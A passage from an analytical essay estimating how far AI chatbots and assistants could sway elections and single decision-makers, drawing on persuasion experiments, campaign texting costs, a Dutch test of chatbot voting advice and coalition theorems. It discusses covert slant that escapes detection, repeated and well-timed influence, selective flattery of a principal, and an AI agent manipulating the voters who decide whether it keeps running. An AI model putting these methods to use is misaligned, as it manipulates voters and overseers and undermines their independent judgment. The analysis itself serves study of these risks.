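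The political experiments in Matz and colleagues' *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) also compared matched with mismatched messages. Participants rated AI-written messages that fitted their ideology as more persuasive and offered more money to politicians who used them. A participant one standard deviation more liberal offered about $2 more out of $100 to a politician with a liberal message than to one with a conservative message. This shows that a mismatched message is less effective than a matched one, but not that sending liberals and conservatives different messages works better than sending everyone the same good message.

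*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports a much larger increase, of 81.2%, in the odds of persuasion, but it compares GPT-4 with personal data to human debaters without it. The figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a human with an AI, so it doesn't measure what personalization adds. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless cites it as the effect of personalization.

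If matching does make a message more persuasive, warning people about it may not protect them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings in three studies in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. Personality-matched advertisements remained more persuasive than others even with the warnings.

### Same argument, different wording

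*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared tailored messages with general ones in two experiments, one on immigration and one on schools, each with about 1,800 Americans. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view, though some participants had no clear view to begin with. Some participants read a general message, and others read one based on their age, religion, income, party and other details. Two more groups had short conversations with GPT-4. Most methods moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message was not clearly better than the general one.

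The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 2 points. They could have missed a gain of 1 point, which would be a quarter or more of the whole effect. A gain of 70% would have been around 2 or 3 points, so they probably would have detected it.

Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarize the main argument of each text in one sentence. The tailored and general messages differed in wording but made largely the same main arguments. The researchers intended this so they could test customization without also changing the quality of the arguments. In the reservoir example, however, tailoring helps because commuters hear a different argument, rather than hearing about the cost in different words. The matched videos in the 2022 experiments could make entirely different cases, and a model chose between them using evidence about what had worked. This may be why those experiments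 found a larger gain.

### Personalizing a conversation

In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI more useful information than demographics. They tried three methods:

- They added the participant's initial opinion, and the participant's own written explanation of it, to the chatbot's instructions.
- They trained models on past conversations together with those opinions and explanations, plus nine facts such as age, ideology and party.
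- They gave the same data to a reward model that chose the chatbot's replies.

Averaged over the three methods, personalization added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any study. The effect is almost certainly real, but it is only about 5% of the 8.5 points chatbots achieved without personalization. Telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence added more than five times as much. If the town's help line talked to 500 voters, personalization would convert about two more of them, and on average fewer than one of those conversions would last a month.

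Lin and colleagues removed personalization from some of the chatbots in their Polish election experiment. This made no significant difference to which candidate people said they would vote for, but the test could have missed a difference of several points. Even the estimated effect of the standard chatbot on support for Rafał Trzaskowski had an uncertainty of about 5 points either way.

Personalization seemed to matter for turnout, but the evidence is weak. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the standard chatbot on his side raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with the opposing chatbot. Without personalization, the effect was 5.2 points lower (interval 1.0 to 9.4), which eliminates it. But two other changes to the chatbot's instructions produced similar drops, and Karol Nawrocki's supporters showed no such effect even with the standard chatbot. The 4.4 points were probably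 partly luck.

A chatbot with no profile of a person can still adapt to what that person says. If a caller tells the help line that patching will only delay the inevitable, the chatbot can answer that objection without knowing the caller's age or party. The "untailored" chatbots in these experiments could do the same, so the comparison measures only what a profile adds beyond what people reveal in conversation. A leaflet can't adapt to its reader's replies, so a good profile could matter more for leaflets than for conversations.

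### Would knowing people better help?

An AI assistant that someone has used for years may have far more information about them than any of these experiments used, including what they worry about, whom they trust and which arguments have changed their mind before. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that tailoring might work better with some hard-to-get piece of information, or with repeated contact. The 2008 Oregon campaign, which seems to have won votes by correcting one mistaken belief, is an encouraging example for anyone trying to influence voters.

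Whether better data would help depends on why the gains have been small so far. Suppose a chatbot chooses among ten arguments that are equally good on average, but each person finds some more convincing than others. If these personal differences follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and the chatbot's predictions of them have a correlation of $\rho$ with the truth, then

$$\text{gain from tailoring} \approx 1.54 \times \rho \times s$$

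where 1.54 is how many standard deviations above average the best of ten draws typically is. If $s$ is 2 points, a gain of 0.43 means that $\rho$ is only 0.14, and perfect predictions would add about 3 points. If $s$ is 0.3 points, the same gain means that $\rho$ is already 0.93, and even a complete record of someone's life would add almost nothing.

The experiments can't distinguish these cases. Most research finds that different groups respond to political messages in similar ways, which suggests a small $s$. But people within a group could differ widely, and trials don't measure the effect on each person.

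The 2025 results give some reason to doubt that more data would help much. A person's own explanation of their opinion on an issue seems to be some of the most useful information for persuading them, yet even methods that used it added less than a point. A long chat history would contain many more facts about the person, but most would have nothing to do with the issue.

It is also hard for an AI to learn by trial and error what persuades one person. Suppose someone's answers on a 0–100 scale vary randomly by about 10 points from one occasion to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one kind of argument moves this person 2 points more than another kind does, an AI would have to try each about 390 times. If the difference were 10 points, 16 tries of each would be enough. Repeated conversations could therefore reveal that a person is much more susceptible to one kind of argument,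 but not the small differences that most of this research has looked for. The person's opinions would also change over the course of the conversations.

Two experiments from 2026 used richer profiles, but neither shows how much tailoring adds to political persuasion. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, participants reported their political orientation and values as well as their demographics before reading arguments on ten political topics. Every persuasive message was personalized, so the experiment can't show what personalization contributed. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over time and compared personalization based on an AI's memory with personalization based on a survey, but it studied personal advice, not politics. No published experiment seems to have compared a persuasive AI that has months of a voter's conversations with the same AI without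 them.

An AI with millions of users could try many arguments and use on each person the ones that had worked on people with similar histories, much as the 2022 experiments did with videos, so it wouldn't have to learn about each person separately. It would still need to know whose opinions had changed, and callers might become suspicious if a help line asked them all how they planned to vote before and after each call.

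## Getting persuasion to enough voters

Researchers have mostly studied how much a message persuades each recipient, not how many people receive it. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that the number of recipients usually matters more because it varies far more. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. For example, the best of six campaign advertisements is typically about 65% more persuasive than an average one, so a campaign would gain more by showing the average one to twice as many people than by switching to the best one.

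Persuasiveness varies more between formats. In the US election experiment, one AI conversation produced about 1.3 conversions per 100 people, compared with roughly 0.015 for one television impression. Part of this gap exists because the first number comes from a survey and the second from election returns, but a conversation is almost certainly more persuasive. It is also much harder to arrange, because people have to choose to talk to a chatbot, whereas anyone watching television may see an advertisement.

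### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both factors in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They use John Zaller's idea that persuasion has two steps, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. Survey experiments skip the first step by paying people to receive the message.

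The research began with two survey experiments on 10,417 people. In the first, participants either watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants or discussed the policy by text with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both the video and the chatbot raised support by about 13 points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a person or admitted to being an AI. In the second experiment, which covered three policies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models were more persuasive than a video on the tuition question.

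To find out what the first step costs, the researchers then tried to get people to talk to a chatbot in three ways. They assumed that each conversation would have the same 5-point effect as in the survey five weeks later, so

$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{\text{cost per conversation}}{0.05}$$

| Recruitment method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram advertisements, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
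| The same, with an offer of $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter with YouTube advertisements would cost $100. That estimate depends on how much weaker an advertisement is in real life than in a survey. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals, whose answers ranged from 1% to 60% of the survey effect, with a median of 14%. They used 1%, the most pessimistic answer, for advertisements but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full survey effect. With the median answer, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot estimates. If the chatbot kept only half its survey effect, its cost per persuaded voter would rise to between $96 and $148.

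The chatbot prices are also optimistic because anyone who typed a single statement counted as having had a conversation, although participants in the survey experiments typically took four turns. In the trial that offered $1, 73 of 102 people typed a second statement. Counting only those 73 raises the price from $53 to about $73. People from Prolific also engaged more readily with the chatbot than people who came from the advertisements, so the survey effect may not carry over to the people a campaign would recruit.

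Chen and colleagues conclude that usual campaign methods are easier to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active US users, and talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500. The $1 offer reached 8,253 people and led to the 73 longer conversations, a rate of 0.9%. Showing the offer to half of all American adults would persuade about 57,000. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000.

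The two methods look almost equally effective per person who sees the chatbot invitation or the advertisement. Each person who sees the invitation has a 0.9% chance of having a conversation, which has a 5% chance of persuading them, so the overall chance is about 0.044%. The assumed figure for a YouTube advertisement is 0.05%. Under these assumptions, the chatbot has a much stronger effect on each person who talks to it, but this is offset by the 99% of people who see the invitation and don't talk to it.

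### The price of Wisconsin

Donald Trump would have won Wisconsin in 2020 if 10,342 Biden voters had switched to him. At the AI estimate of $48 to $74 per conversion, persuading them would have cost about $0.5 to $0.8 million. At the television estimate of $200 per net vote, closing the 20,682-vote margin would have cost about $4.1 million. AI looks five to eight times cheaper, but the two estimates use different units and are based on different outcomes.

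Chen and colleagues use "persuaded voter", "vote" and "net vote" interchangeably to mean one more person who supports a policy. If that person previously opposed it, the margin shifts by two votes, so each net vote costs half as much as each persuaded voter, or $24 to $37. But their measure groups indifferent people with opponents, and someone who moves from indifference to support may add only one net vote. If everyone persuaded added only one, closing the Wisconsin margin would cost $1.0 to $1.5 million.

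What people are voting on matters more than the units. Wisconsin was choosing a president, and conversations change presidential votes much less than they change support for a tuition policy. The table below applies the recruitment costs of $2.39 to $3.68 per conversation to the effects in the 2024 presidential experiment, which were about 2.6 net votes per 100 conversations immediately and 0.9 a month later.

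| Method and outcome | Price per net vote | Cost of the Wisconsin margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, policy support after five weeks | $24–37 | $0.5–0.8 million |
| Chatbot, presidential vote, immediately | $92–142 | $1.9–2.9 million |
| Chatbot, presidential vote, after a month | $266–409 | $5.5–8.5 million |
| Television, Senate races | $200 | $4.1 million |
| Television, presidential races | $365 | $7.5 million |

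After the conversation's effect has faded for a month, AI costs about as much as television. The chatbot rows are still based on the assumption that survey answers translate fully into votes, while the television prices come from election results.

A campaign large enough to flip Wisconsin would have to pay more than any of these prices. At 5 conversions per 100 conversations, it would need about 207,000 conversations. If it showed the $1 offer to all 3.3 million of the state's voters and 0.9% of them had a conversation, it would get about 29,000 conversations and 1,500 conversions, a seventh of what it needed. It would then have to offer more money or keep inviting people who had already ignored it, and either would make each additional conversation more expensive.

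Television has a large enough audience, but its advertising time also gets more expensive near an election because several campaigns want it. The other side would probably notice a sudden $4 million in spending in one state and match it.

### Campaigns that text first

In the 2026 midterms, a growing number of US campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, which provides this service, told NPR that about 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. His company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations that year.

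That is about one conversation per 100 texts, close to the rate for the $1 offer. Having 207,000 conversations in Wisconsin would then take about 21 million texts, or more than six per voter. A campaign could afford to send that many, but voters might not put up with them. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she was already getting up to five political texts a day, found them very annoying and couldn't tell who was sending them.

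CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that AI texting systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them in his campaign, although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI". Campaigns use the conversations to record what voters care about, and only some try to change minds. The limit is how many voters are willing to talk, and a better model raises it only if its replies make more people want to answer.

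Nobody knows how many campaigns used AI this way. Companies that sell the service told NPR that their clients prefer not to discuss it publicly, partly because they don't know how voters will react. North Dakota and California require campaigns to say in the first message if a voter is talking to a virtual assistant. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, disclosing that the chatbot was an AI didn't make it less persuasive, but participants were paid to talk to it, so disclosure could still reduce the number of voters who reply.

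### Voters who ask an assistant

AI assistants already reach the voters who use them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spends hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. The article cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information with them. That is about a fifth of all adults, though not all of them ask about elections. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that millions of Americans turn to AI for election information.

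Several voters told NPR that they used chatbots for down-ballot races with little news coverage. People know least about the candidates in these races, and advertising has moved the most votes in them. A campaign for state treasurer may struggle to get voters' attention, but a chatbot already has the attention of a voter who asks it who the candidates are.

Suppose a fifth of Wisconsin's 2020 voters, about 660,000 people, had asked the same assistant about the presidential race. Converting 10,342 of them would have required an average effect of 1.6 points that lasted until they voted. In 2024, a chatbot that was trying to persuade people had an effect of about 1.3 points per conversation, measured immediately afterward. One conversation with an assistant that leaned slightly would probably have had an effect well below 1.6 points in such a familiar contest, but on a ballot measure that few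 people had heard of, 1.6 points would be a modest effect.

Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested which parties chatbots recommend. According to Euronews (2025), it gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the authority's press release, reports that one of the same two parties came first in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. The two were the far-right PVV, with 30%, and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, with 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

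If each of the 15 parties in parliament had come first for its own profiles, those two would have come first only about 13% of the time. The University of Amsterdam (2025) also reports that several parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

These recommendations would move more votes from small parties to large ones than from left to right, because the chatbots recommended one party to right-leaning profiles and the other to left-leaning ones. That can still matter a great deal, since the largest party usually leads the talks on forming a government. The centrist party D66 narrowly won the election even though the chatbots rarely recommended it, so the advice didn't decide who came first, although D66 may have lost votes because of it. The test didn't measure whether anyone followed the advice.

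### Influence without an attempt to persuade

People who ask an assistant for information may also change their minds without getting a recommendation. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to use a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 for two tasks. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give liberal, conservative or neutral answers.

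In the first task, participants learned about obscure policies, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. About 81% began by asking what the policy was. In the second task, they acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and asked the chatbot for feedback. Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved about 8% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal version moved about as much the other way. Participants who noticed the bias were influenced too, though the comparison with those who didn't notice it wasn't randomized.

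Even the neutral version moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on some topics, so explaining an unfamiliar policy can apparently change people's views of it without any deliberate slant. But the researchers intentionally slanted the other versions, chose policies that few people had opinions about, and measured the effects immediately.

Other experiments used subtler influences. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 336 people and found that chatbots that only framed the issue around certain values changed how participants would set US defence spending, compared with a neutral chatbot. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary summaries of historical events by popular chatbots shifted readers' social and political opinions. According to Dolan (2026),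 this happened even when the facts were accurate and the questions neutral.

It is fairly clear that an assistant's slant can change opinions on unfamiliar subjects. It is not clear that the slant of today's assistants has changed an election, because none of these experiments measured votes and the BallotBot trial in California found no clear effect on reported votes.

To steer an election, an assistant also has to influence voters consistently in one direction. Suppose those 660,000 conversations change 2% of people's votes, or 13,200. If all the changes favor the same side, that side gains 13,200 conversions, but if each is equally likely to go either way, they mostly cancel out and one side typically has a net gain of only about 115.

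Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that reinforces what users already lean towards, leaving them more confident without having learned more. Unlike an assistant that consistently leans towards one side, one that flatters its users could make both sides more stubborn without giving either extra votes.

### What limits the scale

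The strongest limit on campaigns is that people refuse to talk. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which the researchers acknowledge would be hard to reproduce without paying people. They add that messaging platforms' identity checks may keep persuasive AI away from its targets. According to the London School of Economics (LSE), the researchers in the 2025 study of 19 models said that long conversations full of information are the most persuasive but may be the hardest to get outside a study. An assistant can also refuse to discuss politics, as Johnson's ChatGPT once did. When it later helped him compare candidates, it said it shouldn't tell him how to vote.

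Distrust makes AI less persuasive but doesn't stop it from persuading people. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, with a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from the other party. The warning reduced persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). Of those who read it, 22% completely reversed their view, compared with 34% of those who didn't. They also wrote more and argued back more.

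Almost three-quarters of the effect remained after the warning. In an election, though, distrust would be strongest among the people an influencer most needs to persuade. A chatbot known for favouring Democrats might keep its influence over Democrats, whose votes the party already has, but lose some influence over Republicans. The warning also made people less willing to use AI this way again, so it would reduce the number of people reached as well as the effect on each.

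Repeating a message could make up for its small effect, but there is little evidence on how much. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that the effect of one short article or video can last up to a week. They concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of people to detect how the effects of repeated exposures add up.

Simple arithmetic shows why the frequency of contact matters. If a third of an effect survives each month and every contact works as well as the first, monthly contacts can build up to at most

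$$1 + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots = 1.5$$

times the effect of one. Daily contacts could build up to about 28 times. A campaign would be lucky to get one conversation a month with a voter, but many people talk to an assistant every day.

The 28 is an upper limit, since the tenth argument for the same side probably adds less than the first, and repetition can backfire. In an experiment described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Those biased against scientific authority found the messages increasingly exhausting and became less supportive of climate action, while those biased in its favour became more supportive. An assistant that kept repeating an argument could put off the users it was meant to persuade. Slightly favouring one side in answers to many different questions might avoid this, but no experiment has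 tested this approach over months.

Opponents can also use AI. There seems to be no published experiment in which rival AIs campaign for the same people's votes, so any estimate has to come from arithmetic. Suppose one side holds 200,000 conversations and the other 150,000, both sides make 5 conversions per 100 conversations, and each conversion is worth two net votes. The larger campaign gains only 5,000 net votes instead of 20,000, so each net vote costs it four times as much. Cheap AI makes such opposition more likely. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals, which would make elections harder for any one campaign to steer.

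### Why an assistant meets less opposition

A campaign's opponents watch what it does and respond. Its television advertisements are public, and voters can pass its texts on to a journalist. A conversation with an AI assistant is private, and the voter usually started it to get help with a decision. Rival campaigns can't reply within the conversation or buy an equal number of conversations in which the same assistant leans the other way.

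Competition between assistants would help if they leaned in different directions and voters consulted several. The Dutch test gives some reason to doubt that they lean differently, because its four chatbots each came from a different company and still tended to favour the same two parties. If assistants share a lean, asking a second one for confirmation could make a voter more confident in biased advice. Opponents may also win back almost no votes ($b$ close to zero), because nobody realizes there is anything to oppose.

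This advantage depends on the lean staying unnoticed. The Dutch authority used invented voters to find one, and published its findings about a week before the election. If an assistant recommended one of two candidates 52% of the time instead of 50%, a tester would need about 4,900 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which software could ask cheaply. A tester would find it harder to measure a lean that appears only in which facts the assistant mentions first, or in answers that draw on a user's past conversations, because the tester would first have to decide what a neutral answer looks like.

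The town's help line has most of an assistant's advantages. People call it about their water bills or the roadworks, so it doesn't have to pay anyone to listen. The reservoir's supporters can put up posters, but they can't join the calls. In the earlier example, the help line's conversations led to 20 lasting conversions and a tied vote. The supporters could try to convince callers that the help line was biased, but they would first have to find out what it was telling people. If they convinced every caller, and this reduced the help line's effect by 28%, it would make about 14 lasting conversions and the reservoir would win by 506 votes to 494.

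## Whether a collective is easier to steer than one person

The town could let one person choose between building the reservoir and patching the old one, instead of holding a referendum. If that person were as persuadable as the average voter, a close referendum would be much easier to steer than the person, and a lopsided one would be harder. But someone who can decide alone is rarely an average voter. A mayor may know far more about reservoirs than most people in town, or may talk to the town's AI system every day and rely on it.

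### The same push on one voter and on a majority

Suppose the help line raises the town's support for patching by 2 percentage points. If the town draws one voter by lot and does what that voter wants, the help line changes the result 2% of the time, because 2 in every 100 voters have changed their minds. This is true whether patching started with 10% support or 50%.

Under majority rule it makes an enormous difference. A small shift $\delta$ in vote share flips the result with a probability of about $\delta \times f(\tfrac12)$, where $f(\tfrac12)$ is the probability density of an even split. The majority vote is therefore easier to steer than the randomly drawn voter if

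$$f(\tfrac12) > 1$$

and harder if the density is below 1. The density would be exactly 1 if every vote share from 0 to 100% were equally likely. With the 4-point forecast error used earlier, it is about 10 when forecasters expect an even split, and a 2-point push then flips the result 19% of the time. If they expect patching to get only 35% of the vote, the figure is 0.05%. For small pushes, the majority vote is easier to steer whenever patching's expected share is between about 41% and 59%.

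Whether a lottery or a majority vote is easier to steer depends on the level of support. Under both rules, patching's chance of winning rises from 0 to 100% as its expected support rises from 0 to 100%. Each percentage point of support adds one point to that chance under the lottery, but under a majority vote almost all of the increase happens when support is near 50%.

In a US House race picked at random, the two rules are almost equally easy to steer. By the earlier estimate, a 2-point shift would change only about 11 of the 435 results, or 2.5%, because most seats are safe. An influencer who can choose which races to enter, or an AI that happens to serve a closely divided town, is much more likely to change the result.

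The gap between steering a collective and steering one person is widest when voters decide independently. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) starts from Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter independently has a slightly better than even chance of choosing one candidate, that candidate's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. In a large electorate, a tiny push that moves each voter's probability past one half can therefore decide the election, although real electorates are far less sensitive than this model implies.

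Influences on individual voters cancel out in a large vote only if they push in different directions. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2026), in *Generative AI voting*, had language models fill in ballots on behalf of real voters in US elections and a Swiss city's participatory budget. The combined results matched the human results better than the individual ballots did. A slant shared by all the models would still affect the combined result.

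For a particular person instead of a randomly drawn one, let $p_1$ be the amount by which the AI can raise the chance that this person picks its preferred option. The person is easier to steer than the electorate if

$$p_1 > \delta \times f(\tfrac12)$$

In an evenly split town, the AI's effect on the mayor would have to be about ten times its average effect on voters for her to be the easier target. But that average includes everyone the help line doesn't reach. In the first version of the example, its 4-point effect on callers shrank to a 1-point shift across the town by voting day, which flips an evenly split referendum about 10% of the time. The help line can talk to the mayor on the day of the decision, so its effect on her is the full 4 points. She would have to be two and a half times as persuadable as an ordinary caller to be the easier target. If forecasters expected patching to get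 only 44% of the vote, the campaign would flip the referendum about 4% of the time, and the mayor and the town would be equally easy to steer.

Steering the town takes 500 conversations, compared with one for the mayor. For a campaign that pays canvassers, that difference would be enough to make the mayor the easier target. It matters much less for an AI that is already talking to the voters.

### How few voters can control the result

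Computer scientists have studied a harsher kind of steering, in which someone controls votes outright. Ben-Or and Linial (1985) asked how a group can make a fair random decision when some of its members cheat. The honest members vote by flipping coins, and the cheats see those votes before casting their own. If one person decides for everybody, controlling that person is enough. Under majority rule among 1,000 voters, about 72 cheats can get the result they want 99% of the time. Among a million voters, it takes about 2,300 cheats, or only 0.23% of the voters.

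Ben-Or and Linial showed that dictatorship is the rule most sensitive to cheating and that some rules are considerably more robust than majority voting. Their best-known example divides voters into small groups and passes a proposal if every member of at least one group supports it. With 89 groups of seven, a proposal passes half the time if everyone votes by coin flip. A single voter changes the result once in 128 votes, compared with once in 31 under majority rule with the same 623 people. But seven cheats in the same group can pass anything they like, even though each has little influence alone.

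Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved in 1988 that no yes-or-no rule avoids this problem entirely if it gives each side a fair chance when $n$ voters decide by coin flip. Under any such rule, some voter has an influence of at least about $\log n / n$. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) uses the example with small groups to show that this bound can't be improved. According to *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a set of lecture notes, if an extra vote also never hurts the candidate who gets it, either candidate can win 99% of the time by bribing a share of the voters proportional to $1/\log n$. That share shrinks slowly, halving as the electorate grows from a thousand voters to a million.

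Miklós Ajtai and Linial later found rules that come close to this limit. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) reports that these rules withstand any coalition up to a size proportional to $n/(\log n)^2$. In a large electorate, that is far more than the few multiples of $\sqrt{n}$ that are enough to steer a majority vote. The theorems don't specify the constants, so they don't give a coalition size for a town of 1,000.

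The results also change when voters don't flip fair coins. *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (2019) allows each voter to lean either way. A slightly larger coalition, proportional to $n \log\log n/\log n$, can still force one of the two outcomes, but it may not be able to choose which. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved a similar result for ballots with any number of options, such as scores, with a coalition proportional to $n/\sqrt{\log n}$.

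All of these theorems assume that the honest voters decide independently, so they overstate how fragile majority rule is. If influences common to all the voters make the vote share uncertain by 4 points, someone would have to control about 16% of the voters to win an evenly split contest 99% of the time, which is 160 people in the town and 160,000 in an electorate of a million. The theorems also assume outright control of votes, and persuasion is weaker. If a conversation converts one person in 25, converting 80 opponents, half of those 160 people, takes 2,000 conversations with opponents, more than the town has voters.

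### Supermajorities and repeated votes

Raising the threshold for passing a proposal from 50% to 60% changes the level of expected support at which the vote is easiest to steer. If forecasters expect an even split, a 2-point push raises the proposal's chance of reaching 60% from 0.6% to 2.3%. This 1.7-point increase is slightly smaller than the push's 2-point effect on a randomly drawn voter. If forecasters expect 60% support, the vote is as easy to steer as one expected to split evenly under majority rule.

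Which option wins by default also matters. Suppose the new reservoir needs 60% of the vote and forecasters expect it to get exactly that. A help line that steers voters toward patching the old one can raise its chance of success from 50% to 69% by moving 2 in every 100 voters to its side, even though most of the town disagrees with it. A supermajority rule makes it harder for an AI to bring about change but easier for it to preserve the status quo.

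Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani describe an extreme case in which each of $n$ voters has a 1-in-$n$ chance of objecting, and a single objection blocks the proposal. With 1,000 voters, the proposal passes about 37% of the time. One cheat can always block it, but 50 cheats trying to pass it raise its chance only to 39%.

Holding a second vote helps mainly if persuasion fades. Suppose patching has to win two evenly split referendums, and opinion moves independently before each. Without influence, it wins both 25% of the time. If the help line keeps up a 2-point push through both votes, this rises to 48%, a larger gain than the same push would produce in a single vote. If the push has worn off entirely by the second vote, patching wins both 35% of the time. A second vote therefore protects better against a campaign that stops after the first vote than against an assistant people talk to every day.

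Procedures with many rounds can, in theory, resist coalitions better. Alon and Naor (2002), in *Coin-flipping games immune against linear-sized coalitions*, proved that some multi-round games limit a coalition's influence to a constant multiple of its share of the players. A fair lottery is similar, because a coalition of 5% of the voters has a 5% chance of including the person drawn.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) applies thresholds and repeated votes to AI. It models a community that decides each period whether an AI agent may keep running and how much computing power it gets. People spend a special currency for or against the agent. Each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, so five supporters who give 4 units each count for 100, while one opponent who gives 36 counts for 36. The agent needs a larger margin to start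 than to continue.

This formula makes it hard for one rich person to buy the result, but it rewards whoever can persuade many people a little. A sixth supporter who gives 4 units raises the total from 100 to 144. The lower margin for continuing also helps an agent that is already running and can talk to the voters. Chandra and colleagues say the central open problem for their design is that the agent could manipulate the voters who govern it. Voters judge the agent partly by its past behaviour, which the agent controls. Their main safeguard is to tie payments and liability to verifiable outcomes, such as whether the electricity grid stayed up, rather than to how people feel about the agent.

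### Why one person may be easier to steer

An AI assistant that talks every day to the person it works for can return to a subject after that person has thought about it, answer new doubts, and raise it again just before the decision. Tailoring seems to add little to a single conversation, so the assistant's advantage in steering one person probably comes more from repeated, well-timed conversations than from a detailed profile.

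There is good evidence that one-to-one dialogue can change beliefs for a long time. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model that argued against it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still as low two months later, whereas the effects of AI conversations on political preferences mostly faded within a month.

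Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether this depends on people seeing AI as impartial. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and found no detectable difference between the groups. On a 100-point scale, confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 for other beliefs that experts reject.

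Persuasion may not explain all of this fall. The researchers excluded people whose initial confidence was below 50, and people selected for high ratings tend to give lower ones the second time. Every participant also heard counterarguments, so there was no comparison group that had an unrelated conversation. The 2024 study had one, so its evidence is stronger. In both experiments the facts supported the AI's side, and it may be harder to talk a mayor out of a true belief.

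A single decision-maker also has a kind of margin, which is how far she is from being undecided, so a 10-point change in her confidence may not change her decision. Suppose the mayor chooses the reservoir if her support for it is above 50 on the day, and that her support varies unpredictably by about 15 points. If her support averages 50, an argument that lowers it by 10 points changes her decision 25% of the time. If it averages 80, the same argument changes her decision 7% of the time.

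Flattery could make a principal easier to steer, but it works less directly than argument. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) recounts that a chatbot became more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, after OpenAI began training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that adding these ratings had weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. Research summarized in *The Company You Keep* (2026) found that sycophantic AI can make people less willing to resolve conflicts, less likely to correct their misconceptions and more impressed with themselves.

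*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) argues that models trained to satisfy people may be predisposed to move towards the user's position, so that influence in a long conversation runs both ways. An assistant that agrees with everything the mayor thinks doesn't steer her, but one that flatters her selectively does. If she has mixed feelings about the reservoir, it might call her doubts perceptive and not mention her enthusiasm. She might also stop consulting people who disagree with her.

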